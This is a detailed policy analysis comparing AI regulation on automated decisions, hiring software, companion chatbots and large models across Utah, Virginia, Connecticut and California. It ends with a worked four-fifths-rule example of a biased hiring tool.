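More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump on March 3, asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed to exceptions in his December 2025 executive order, which told White House advisers not to recommend overriding state child safety laws.

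The bill failed despite the letter. Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside, and the House never took a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The memo is the most likely reason the bill failed after winning unanimous support in committee, though it might have failed for other reasons. Bills on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots were still advancing in late February (Cabrera, 2026).

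## Bills built on Colorado's first law in Virginia and Connecticut

Texas legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care from their bill before it came to a vote. Virginia's legislature passed a bill containing that duty in February 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's 2024 and 2025 bills also began with the duty, but the AI law the state enacted in 2026 leaves it out. Influence between Connecticut and Colorado ran both ways, since Rodriguez had drawn on a Connecticut bill when he wrote Colorado's 2024 Act.

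### How Virginia defined high-risk systems

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored Virginia's House Bill 2094, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025). The bill used Colorado's vocabulary of developers, deployers and high-risk systems but covered much less software.

Colorado's first law treated an output as a substantial factor if it assisted a decision and could have altered it. Virginia's bill also required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that someone used it to decide without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human".

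If a leasing agent in Richmond read a software's score for an applicant alongside her references and pay slips and then rejected her, Colorado's 2024 Act would have covered the score, but Virginia's bill probably would not have, because the agent weighed it with other evidence. The bill is less clear about an agent who accepts whatever the software suggests without real thought. Its wording does not settle whether the agent's involvement alone would have exempted the landlord.

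The bill was also narrower in other ways. It applied only to software based on machine learning, so a points formula written by a person would not have qualified. It covered decisions to provide or deny something but not decisions about its cost or terms, so it probably would not have applied to charging a tenant higher rent. It excluded software that performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment, an exemption that sellers of screening scores might have tried to claim. It also excluded 19 technologies outright, without the circular condition in Colorado's list.

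The bill's list of consequential decisions included parole and marital status, which Colorado's did not, but this would have had little practical effect because the bill did not apply to government bodies, which make nearly all such decisions. The bill covered "access to employment" but defined consumers to exclude people acting in an employment context. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, thought job applicants were ostensibly protected. An employee passed over for promotion would have had a weaker claim.

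### Virginia's duties, exemptions and penalties

The bill would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, with a presumption of compliance like Colorado's. Developers would have had to document a system's uses, limits and testing, and their steps to prevent discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk-management program, and an impact assessment before first using a system and before using any significant update. Unlike Colorado's law, the bill did not require yearly reassessments or reports of discrimination to the attorney general.

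A rejected person would have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, but only if the decision used personal data that the person had not supplied directly. A landlord who scored applicants using only their application forms would not have had to explain a rejection.

Only the attorney general could have sued. The maximum penalty was lower than Colorado's, at $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for a willful one, plus legal costs. The attorney general could have given a company 45 days to fix a violation.

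Consumer advocates, like business groups, opposed the bill. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argued that loopholes would have made it "almost meaningless in practice". The bill's text partly supports that complaint. One exemption protected a company's ability to take steps a consumer requests before entering into a contract, and a rental application is arguably such a request. The bill required courts to read exemptions narrowly, so a judge might have rejected this argument, but the renter could not have brought the case herself. Other exemptions covered telehealth providers, many systems federal agencies had approved, and banks and insurers whose regulators already supervised their use of AI.

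### Youngkin's veto

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 on February 20, 2025, by narrow margins, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2025). A day earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had written to Governor Glenn Youngkin urging a veto. The Chamber argued that nobody had properly studied how the bill's liability and impact-assessment rules would affect small businesses, or whether they conflicted with existing state law.

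Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, and the House of Delegates sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy (2025). In a statement that StateScoop quotes, he called the bill a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" that would stifle innovation. He also pointed to his January 2024 executive order and a state AI task force. The order set guidelines for the executive branch, so it would not have helped a renter turned down by a private landlord.

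His other main argument was that the bill's rigid rules would fall hardest on startups and small firms without large legal departments. The bill did not exempt small firms, while Colorado had excused some of them from its most expensive duties. But a small Virginia firm could have avoided most of the bill's requirements by having a person seriously consider each decision. The National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reports an estimate of nearly $30 million in compliance costs for AI developers. It is hard to say whether that would have been a heavy cost without knowing how many developers would have shared it.

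Maldonado's bill would have required companies to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks of discrimination, and only where software made the decision with little human thought. In a reply quoted in *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*, she overstated the bill by saying it "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other areas.

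Davis Polk noted that people had seen the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, but Youngkin still found it too burdensome. The concessions had reduced support for it among consumer groups without winning over the Chamber, which objected to the bill's basic approach and wanted lawmakers to rely on existing law first.

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, so a sponsor who revives HB 2094 no longer has to overcome his objections. But a stronger bill would probably lose more business support, and a weaker one would give consumer groups little reason to back it.

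### Connecticut's first attempt, in 2024

The main sponsor in Connecticut was Senator James Maroney, a Democrat who had become the legislature's specialist on data privacy and AI. A committee version of his Senate Bill 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination more broadly than the law Colorado passed that spring. It covered a condition in which an AI system materially increases the risk of "unjustified" different treatment or impact, so a company might have had to worry, unlike in Colorado, about a gap in outcomes that existing discrimination law allowed.

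Connecticut's bill would have required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care from July 2025, according to DataGuidance's *Connecticut*. Maroney narrowed the bill during April 2024, but its general framework remained intact, according to *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) from CBIA, the state's main business association.

The Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 on April 24, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2024). The more serious opponent was the Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, a former businessman, who feared that the bill would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier among the states (Newsday, 2024). He also opposed regulating AI state by state (Lazzaro, *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*,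 2024).

Governor Lamont's staff objected to the first seven sections, which contained most of the rules for companies. House Speaker Matt Ritter told reporters that lawmakers were "stuck between him [Maroney] and the governor" (Connecticut Public, 2024). The session ended on May 8 without a House vote. Nine days later Polis, who had similar doubts, signed Colorado's version.

### The second attempt, in 2025

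Maroney's 2025 bill, again numbered SB 2, started out at least as ambitious. It required reasonable care from developers, deployers and "integrators" (companies that build someone else's system into their own products). The duty would have begun in October 2026, according to *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an April analysis by the legislature's Office of Legislative Research.

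CT Mirror (2025) reported that a late-night deal in mid-May cut the bill down and won Republican votes in the Senate. A second OLR analysis, also titled *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows that senators removed the duty of care, the separate duties of developers and integrators, and the rules for general-purpose AI. They kept the disclosure rules for deployers, who would have had to give notice before a consequential decision and explain an adverse one. People could have corrected wrong data, but they could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect data.

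The amended bill kept Colorado's broad test for a substantial factor but removed insurance and private health care from its list of covered decisions. It was close to the law Colorado would enact a year later, giving individuals rights but imposing no general duty to prevent discrimination.

Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted for the bill but told colleagues that it had "a glaring hole in it", according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Governor Lamont was not persuaded, saying the state's consumer-protection laws were already "really strong". The bill failed in the House because he threatened a veto, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). Removing the duty of care had satisfied many Republican senators but not the governor,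 so his objections evidently went beyond that clause.

### The profiling rules that passed instead

Connecticut did enact some rules on automated decisions in 2025, by amending its Data Privacy Act through the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025). The act covered many other subjects, which may partly explain why its rules on profiling, or automated predictions about people, attracted less attention than SB 2.

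Since July 1, 2026, people in Connecticut have had a right to contest certain profiling decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. CBIA's *Connecticut Legislative AI, Data Privacy Updates* reports that companies must also let people opt out of profiling used for automated decisions and must carry out impact assessments of that profiling.

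Connecticut requires companies to complete impact assessments for some automated decisions. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, an assessment must describe the personal data, the purpose, the risks and benefits, the safeguards, the performance measures and the monitoring after launch. The requirement applies to profiling activities that a company creates or generates after August 1, 2026. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required much the same document starting the same summer.

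The privacy act generally excludes employees and job applicants. It covers businesses that handle the personal data of at least 35,000 Connecticut consumers, handle "sensitive" data or offer personal data for sale, with some exceptions. A company that scores tenants across the state would probably be covered, but a landlord with 50 apartments might be covered only because of the sensitive data it collects.

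### What changed in 2026

Maroney's third attempt, Senate Bill 5, differed in scope from his earlier bills. This one also included parts of Governor Lamont's own AI bill, according to WSHU's *CT legislature passed several technology, digital safety bills* (2026). The Senate passed it 32 to 4 on April 21 and the House passed it 131 to 17 on May 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). It became law on May 27, according to the law firm Hunton. It is usually called the CART Act, short for Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act.

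In 2024 Governor Ned Lamont argued against acting state by state. Two years later, his office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) quoted him as saying that "it is time for the states to take action". Congress's failure to act gave him a reason to change his mind, but his position changed less than the bill, to which sponsors added protections for children and training for workers. They also limited its new private-sector rules on automated decisions to employment.

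### Employment decisions

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers software whose output "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, or to change the terms of a job. It does not cover decisions about scheduling, productivity monitoring, or workplace health and safety.

Before a covered decision, the employer must give the worker or applicant a written notice. The notice must identify the software by its trade name, explain its purpose, list the categories and sources of personal data it uses, and explain how it will assess that data. If the person interacts with the software directly, as in an automated interview, the employer must tell them they are interacting with software unless that is obvious.

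These notices are more detailed than those under Colorado's 2026 law, which lets a company post a short public statement. But the CART Act entitles the person to nothing more after the decision. An applicant in Hartford would learn which program ranked her résumé, but the employer would not have to tell her that the ranking led to her rejection, correct a mistake in her data or have a person reconsider the decision. Maroney said the law "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process", but a notice does not prevent bias, though it may help someone detect it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that employers need not audit the software for bias or assess its risks.

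Developers must give employers the information they need for the notices, but only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the software for employment decisions. A developer can agree by contract to take over the employer's notice duties.

In September, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) listed the employment notices among rights arriving on October 1, 2026. These sections of the statute took effect that day, but the notice duties apply only to employers that deploy such software on or after October 1, 2027. The act defines "deploy" as putting the technology into use, so an employer that installed a résumé-ranking program in 2026 might argue that it never has to send notices. The state could reply that the employer deploys the program again each time it makes a decision with it.

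Only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties, and a violation counts as an unfair trade practice. The office may allow 60 days to cure a violation, but only if it occurs on or before December 31, 2027, about three months after the duties take effect. Colorado's cure provision lasts three years and is usually mandatory.

### Discrimination claims and bias testing

The CART Act also amends Connecticut's employment discrimination law. Since October 1, 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by showing that software made the decision. Workers can bring these complaints themselves, so enforcement of this part of the law does not depend on the attorney general.

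The amendment also lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider whether the employer tested for bias, including how good, recent and broad the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. For example, an employer might discover that its program recommends 50% of male applicants and 30% of equally qualified women. The test should help the employer's defense if it promptly fixes the program, but could help the other side if it does nothing.

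This is the part of the act closest to Colorado's duty of reasonable care, but it is considerably weaker. An employer that never tests breaks no rule, and some lawyers may advise against testing because it could create evidence of a problem. Still, it gives employers that expect complaints more reason to test than Colorado's 2026 law does.

### Layoff notices

Federal law requires large employers to notify the state before a plant closing or mass layoff. Since October 1, 2026, employers sending that notice to Connecticut's Labor Department must also disclose whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI "or another technological change". The Connecticut provision does not require employers to give workers this information, and it sets no penalty of its own.

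The requirement covers both AI and other technology, so answering yes would not show which was involved. The labor commissioner decides the form of the disclosure and could ask about each separately.

New York's experience suggests that employers may say little about AI's role in layoffs. The state added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, but *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice had cited AI by early December 2026. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The same article cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, of 142,393 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 for which AI was the stated reason. The count does not show how many of those cuts were in New York, but it is hard to believe that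 none were. California has passed a similar requirement, which begins in July 2027.

### Chatbots, large models and state agencies

From January 1, 2027, companies that offer AI companions in Connecticut must have a way to detect users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence and refer them to help. If a reasonable user could mistake the companion for a human, the company must either permanently display a notice that it is not human or show or play the notice repeatedly during continuous use, every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

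For minors, companies must also take measures to prevent romantic or sexual conversations and listed manipulative techniques, such as pretending to be lonely when a child tries to leave. They must give parents tools to manage screen time. The attorney general enforces these rules, and users cannot sue under them.

The rules for large models mainly protect whistleblowers. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most powerful systems. These developers may not punish certain safety employees who report a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, which is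 small for a company of that size, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to comply. Unlike California's law, the act does not require developers to publish a safety framework.

State agencies face stricter rules than private companies. An agency that buys AI technology must complete an impact assessment and post it online at least 60 days before using the technology. Connecticut must also publish a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI systems, including their known risks.

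The act's main dates are spread over more than a year:

| Start | Requirement |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | AI disclosure in layoff notices, whistleblower protection, no "software did it" defense, assessments by state agencies |
| October 1, 2026 | Embedded data showing the origin of AI-made images, audio and video from the most popular generators |
| January 1, 2027 | Companion chatbot rules and anonymous reporting channels |
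| July 1, 2027 | State pilot program for independent checks of AI models |
| October 1, 2027 | Employment notices |
| January 1, 2028 | Limits on personalized social media feeds for minors |

### What Connecticut kept from Colorado's first design

Connecticut never enacted Colorado's 2024 design as a whole, but several parts of it are now law there in different statutes:

| Part of Colorado's 2024 Act | Connecticut at the end of 2026 |
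|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Not required, though testing can count as evidence in employment cases |
| Impact assessment | Required for some profiling under the privacy act, and for state agencies' AI |
| Developer's documentation | Only what employers need for their notices |
| Notice before a decision | Employment only, from October 2027 |
| Reasons, correction and appeal | Not in the CART Act, but people can contest some profiling decisions under the privacy act |
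| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Not required |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Kept for employment notices |

People's protections therefore depend on what they applied for. A job applicant will be told about the software in advance but has no right under the CART Act to challenge the result. A renter gets no advance notice under that act but may be able to contest the decision under the privacy act, if that law covers the company.

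The legislature may revisit some of the missing parts soon. The CART Act set up a working group of industry, labor and academic members to review other states' AI laws and propose legislation, including rules for general-purpose models. The group's report is due by February 1, 2027.

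## California's several statutes and agencies

California has never passed a general AI statute, yet it regulates AI more heavily than almost any other state. Its legislature passes many narrow laws, and its agencies write rules for new software under older laws. A California employer that uses software to hire and manage staff may have to follow privacy regulations, civil-rights regulations and a new labor law.

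The broadest rules on automated decisions come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020. The California Consumer Privacy Act required the agency to write regulations on people's rights to learn about automated decisions and opt out of them. The agency's board adopted the regulations on July 24, 2025, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies that already use software for covered decisions have until January 1, 2027, to send the required notices. Colorado's 2026 law begins to apply on the same day.

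The regulations cover for-profit businesses with high revenue or a lot of personal data. Unlike Connecticut's privacy act, they protect employees and job applicants.

### How the privacy rules became narrower

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) covered technology that made a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it. The last category included technology whose output a person used as a key factor in a decision. If a loan officer relied mainly on a credit score, the rules would have applied even though the officer made the final decision.

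The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. "Substantially replaces" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*).

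An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency would also have given people the right to be notified and to opt out when a company profiled them extensively or used their data to train decision software. The final regulations give those rights only for "significant decisions", which concern finance, housing, education, employment or health care.

The board ordered most of these cuts in April 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, wrote to the agency that he was pleased, and the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

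The board also deleted every reference to artificial intelligence. IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation* reports that members wanted to leave the legislature room for a comprehensive law like Colorado's 2024 Act. The deletion changed little in practice because the regulations still apply to AI that processes personal information, as the California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its official response to comments.

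### Notice, opt-out and access

A business must notify people before it uses covered software to make a significant decision about them. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* lists what the notice must contain, including the software's purpose, how it works and how the business would decide if the person opted out. Colorado's short public notice can omit most of this.

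The opt-out is the main right that Colorado's law lacks, but it has large exceptions. A business can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse one if they use hiring software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. Many job applicants will therefore receive a notice but have no right to opt out.

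People can also ask how the business used the software in their case, including the logic behind it and the outcome, whether or not the decision went against them. They have to request this explanation, whereas in Colorado the company must send one automatically after an adverse outcome.

Inside Privacy's *Navigating California’s New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* notes that significant decisions in California include those about jobs and independent contracting, and that they cover allocating work as well as hiring and firing. Software that alone decides which freelance driver gets a delivery could therefore be covered in California, but Colorado's law appears to exclude freelancers.

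### Risk assessments

California also kept a version of the impact assessment that Colorado dropped. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* lists the activities that require a risk assessment, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, using covered software for a significant decision, and using automated processing to infer a job applicant's or employee's attributes.

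The last item can apply even when a person makes the final decision. An employer whose software scores recorded video interviews may therefore need an assessment even though it doesn't have to notify applicants. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment for activities that began before 2026 and are still going on.

These assessments cover privacy in general, so they do not directly substitute for Colorado's yearly review for discrimination. A business could describe in detail the data it collects and its safeguards without comparing approval rates for different racial groups.

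### What the agency expected the rules to cost

Colorado's legislators argued about compliance costs without an official estimate for private companies. California law requires such an estimate for major regulations. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (August 2024) estimated that the agency's package of regulations would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. More than half of that was for the cybersecurity audits the package requires.

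| Estimated cost to businesses | Before the 2025 cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All the regulations, first year | $3.5 billion | About $1.24 billion |
| Rules on automated decisions, first year | $835 million | $143 million |
| All the regulations, ten years | $10 billion | $4.8 billion |

The estimated first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions fell from about $16,000 to about $2,700 per business, if spread evenly over the 52,326 businesses. The real cost will be higher for companies that use software for these decisions and close to zero for those that do not. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) thought the revised total of $143 million was much too low, because the rules would still apply to AI systems even though the agency had deleted the term.

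The final estimate also includes $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* bases this figure on a reduction in cybercrime, so it is of little use for judging the rules on automated decisions. The agency could not put a value on less discrimination or more control over personal data, which are the main reasons to regulate such decisions.

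The agency expected an additional one-time cost of $44,625 for web forms and additional ongoing costs of $129,035 for complaints and filings. These amounts are also small, though the agency already has its own enforcement staff.

### A recruiter who usually follows the ranking

Suppose a company is hiring accountants in Sacramento and Denver. For each job, software ranks 200 applicants, and the same recruiter reads all 200 files and picks ten people to interview. Usually, nine of those ten are among the software's top ten.

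In Sacramento, the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions probably do not apply, because the recruiter's role counts as human involvement. She understands the ranking, considers it along with the rest of each file and can ignore it. How often she agrees with the software does not matter. The 190 applicants she rejects have no right under these rules to learn that the company ranked them.

In Denver, the software only has to influence the decision for the law to apply, and the attorney general's rules presume that it did because the recruiter reviewed the ranking first. The fact that she read every file would help the company rebut that presumption, but she usually followed the ranking, so it would be hard to show that the ranking had no effect. Unless the company rebuts the presumption, it was required to post a notice and must give each of the 190 an explanation within 30 days.

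The result in Sacramento changes if the recruiter reads only the top 20 files. The software alone has then rejected the other 180 people, so the company must give them advance notice and access to information about the decision. The company may still be able to refuse an opt-out under the hiring exception.

California's test therefore gives companies a reason to put a person in charge of the decision. Littler's *California’s Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, a guide from an employment law firm, suggests that employers ask whether their software "might enable human review", which would keep them outside the rules. This is good for applicants if the recruiter reads the files. If she spends ten seconds on each and approves the list, the company should not qualify for the exemption, but somebody would have to find out, and the applicants are unlikely to complain because nobody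 told them about the software.

### The civil-rights rules for employers

The rejected applicants in Sacramento are better protected against discrimination. The California Civil Rights Council writes regulations under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers most employers with five or more workers. The council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced final approval of rules on automated decision systems on June 30, 2025, and the rules took effect on October 1.

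These rules apply even to software that only helps a person decide. Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the rules as covering AI, algorithms, statistics and other data processing that "facilitate human decision-making" in recruitment, hiring and promotion. The recruiter's ranking software qualifies, so the company cannot avoid the rules by having her read the files.

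An employer can break the law by using such software to discriminate intentionally or by using software with an unjustified disparate impact. A test that measures reaction time, for example, may screen out people with certain disabilities who could do the job. If the ranking software puts far fewer women than equally qualified men in its top ten, a rejected applicant can sue after filing a complaint with the state. Under Texas's AI act, she could not sue, and the state would have to prove intent.

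*California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, lists bias testing among the new requirements. The regulations do not require testing, but they make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defense, much as Connecticut's 2026 act does.

Employers must keep records related to the software for four years, and workers have no right to opt out or appeal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing*. The records would give the applicant good evidence to request in a lawsuit, but she would first have to suspect that she had grounds to sue.

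The final civil-rights rules were also lighter than the first draft. The privacy agency had narrowed its rules to software that replaces a person, but the council did not. It was explaining how a discrimination ban that employers already had to follow applied to new tools.

### Statutes for particular kinds of AI

Four other California laws regulate AI products, mostly without regard to whether anyone uses them to choose tenants or employees:

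| Law | What it regulates | Main duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The largest AI models | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| AB 2013 | Generative AI | Publish a summary of the training data | January 2026 |
| SB 942 | Images, video and audio from popular AI generators | Embed hidden labels, offer visible ones and provide a free detection tool | August 2026 |
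| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI and respond to signs of suicide risk | January 2026 |

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, so far without success. Of the four, SB 243 gives injured users the clearest right to sue. The state alone enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### The general bill that failed

California came closest to a Colorado-style act with AB 1018, a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) reported that the Assembly passed it on June 3, 2025, and described it as similar to Colorado's 2024 Act. The bill would have required companies to test the software they used for important decisions, tell people about it and explain the results.

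The Senate postponed the bill that September. Cost was one objection. LAist reported that the Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, expected the bill to cost up to $300 million a year, but the state's technology department had concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. These positions are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the expense was in the courts and local government.

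Bauer-Kahan revived the bill in August 2026 in a much weaker form. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from the Orange County Business Council, describes the changes fairly, although the council opposed the bill. The new version dropped impact assessments and outside audits. It required explanations and a chance to correct data only after an adverse outcome, and gave companies 30 days for certain notices instead of five. Developers mainly had to supply instructions and technical information.

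This is close to Colorado's 2026 law and shares some of its wording. In the bill text on CalMatters' *AB 1018*, worse terms count as an adverse outcome if they are likely to "materially limit, delay, or effectively deny" access to an opportunity, which is the same test Colorado's law uses. Bauer-Kahan evidently started with a bill like Colorado's first law and ended with one modeled partly on its replacement.

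The weaker bill did not become law either. Its last recorded step came on August 30, when it became ready for a final Senate vote, and the session ended the next day. The business council had stayed opposed because the bill would still have created new duties and lawsuits specific to California, but that does not explain why the Senate did not vote.

Another bill, SB 1248, dealt with automated decisions by state agencies. It stalled in the Senate's budget committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248*.

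### The No Robo Bosses Act

Newsom signed a narrower employment bill, SB 947, on September 30, the last day he could act. The No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, as it is called, deals mainly with discipline and firing. It succeeded SB 7, which he vetoed in 2025. At one stage, SB 7 would have given workers written notice and a right to appeal automated decisions on everything from hiring to schedules.

Employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must tell the worker about the software when announcing the decision. The worker can then ask for a description of the data. No other state bans firing by software alone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The act also forbids employers to use software to predict which workers will exercise their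 legal rights, such as joining a union, and punish them for it.

Suppose a warehouse's software flags a packer for working too slowly and recommends firing her. Under the privacy regulations, the employer could let the software decide if it gave the required notice and offered an opt-out or appeal. Under SB 947, the employer must have a person check first. If the reviewer finds that a broken scanner made the packer look slow, the packer keeps her job. SB 947 does not help the 190 rejected accountants because it does not cover hiring.

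The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that definitions were too broad or missing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The objection has some merit, because an employer will have to work out when it relies "primarily" on a program and whether a manager who glances at a report has corroborated it.

SB 947 was part of a package of nine AI bills that labor unions wanted. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the unions had told Newsom his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the bills and vetoed two that concerned health-care workers. Another of the new laws, AB 1883, restricts workplace surveillance tools that use AI to read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.

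### Auditors, chatbots and medical software

On September 9, Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess the risks of large AI models. The system is voluntary for developers, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*.

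AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance warned that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready. Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind in the country, but WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

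SB 1119, signed a day later, adds to the companion-chatbot law and requires operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also requires age verification and sets default limits on how long a child can chat. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf.

Newsom also signed SB 503, which resembles the duty of care Colorado repealed. It requires developers of software that helps clinicians with diagnosis and treatment to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks of bias. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the bill among the September 30 signings. Companies that sell tenant scores have no equivalent duty in California.

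### Which rules narrowed and which expanded

California's general rules on automated decisions became narrower at almost every stage, while rules for particular products and groups expanded. A general rule affects tens of thousands of businesses, many of which will oppose it, whereas a chatbot law affects far fewer companies and has the support of worried parents. The unions were also able to bargain with a governor who had presidential ambitions.

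| Subject | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy agency's rules on automated decisions | From software that facilitates a decision to software that replaces the person deciding | Narrowed before adoption |
| Civil-rights rules on employment software | Lighter duties than in the first draft | Narrowed before adoption |
| AB 1018, general bill | Assessments and audits removed | Narrowed, then failed |
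| SB 947, successor to SB 7 | Mainly discipline and firing, not hiring or schedules | Narrowed, then enacted |
| Companion chatbots | Risk assessments, audits and age verification added | Expanded |
| Labels on AI content | Ban on removing digital watermarks added | Expanded |
| Medical decision software | Reasonable efforts to reduce bias | New |
| AI auditors | Voluntary verification and a compulsory registry | New |

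## One hiring tool under six states' laws

Suppose a logistics company with 2,000 employees hires dispatchers in Colorado, Utah, Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and California in February 2027. It has used the same purchased AI software to rank applicants since 2025. The software advances everyone who scores above a cutoff, and recruiters read only those applicants' files. It advances 300 of the 1,000 men who apply and 210 of the 1,000 women. Nobody at the company or the developer meant to disadvantage women.

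### The four-fifths calculation

The *four-fifths rule* compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

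The company advanced 30% of men and 21% of women. Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The ratio would have met the threshold if 240 women had advanced.

The rule doesn't account for the number of applicants, so it can mislead. If 10 men and 10 women apply and the software advances three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but advancing one more woman would have closed the gap. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the software advances 30% of the men and 25% of the women, the ratio is 0.83, which is acceptable under the rule, even though a gap that size would almost never arise by chance.

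Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and often look for a gap of at least two or three standard deviations. The company's gap is about 4.6 standard deviations. If men and women had the same chance of advancing, a gap this large would appear about four times in a million.

The figures look like weaker evidence of a disparity in a single state. If applicants are spread evenly, the software advances about 50 of 167 men and 35 of 167 women in each state. The ratio is still 0.70, but the gap is only 1.9 standard deviations, so a woman suing under one state's law would want the company's figures from all six.

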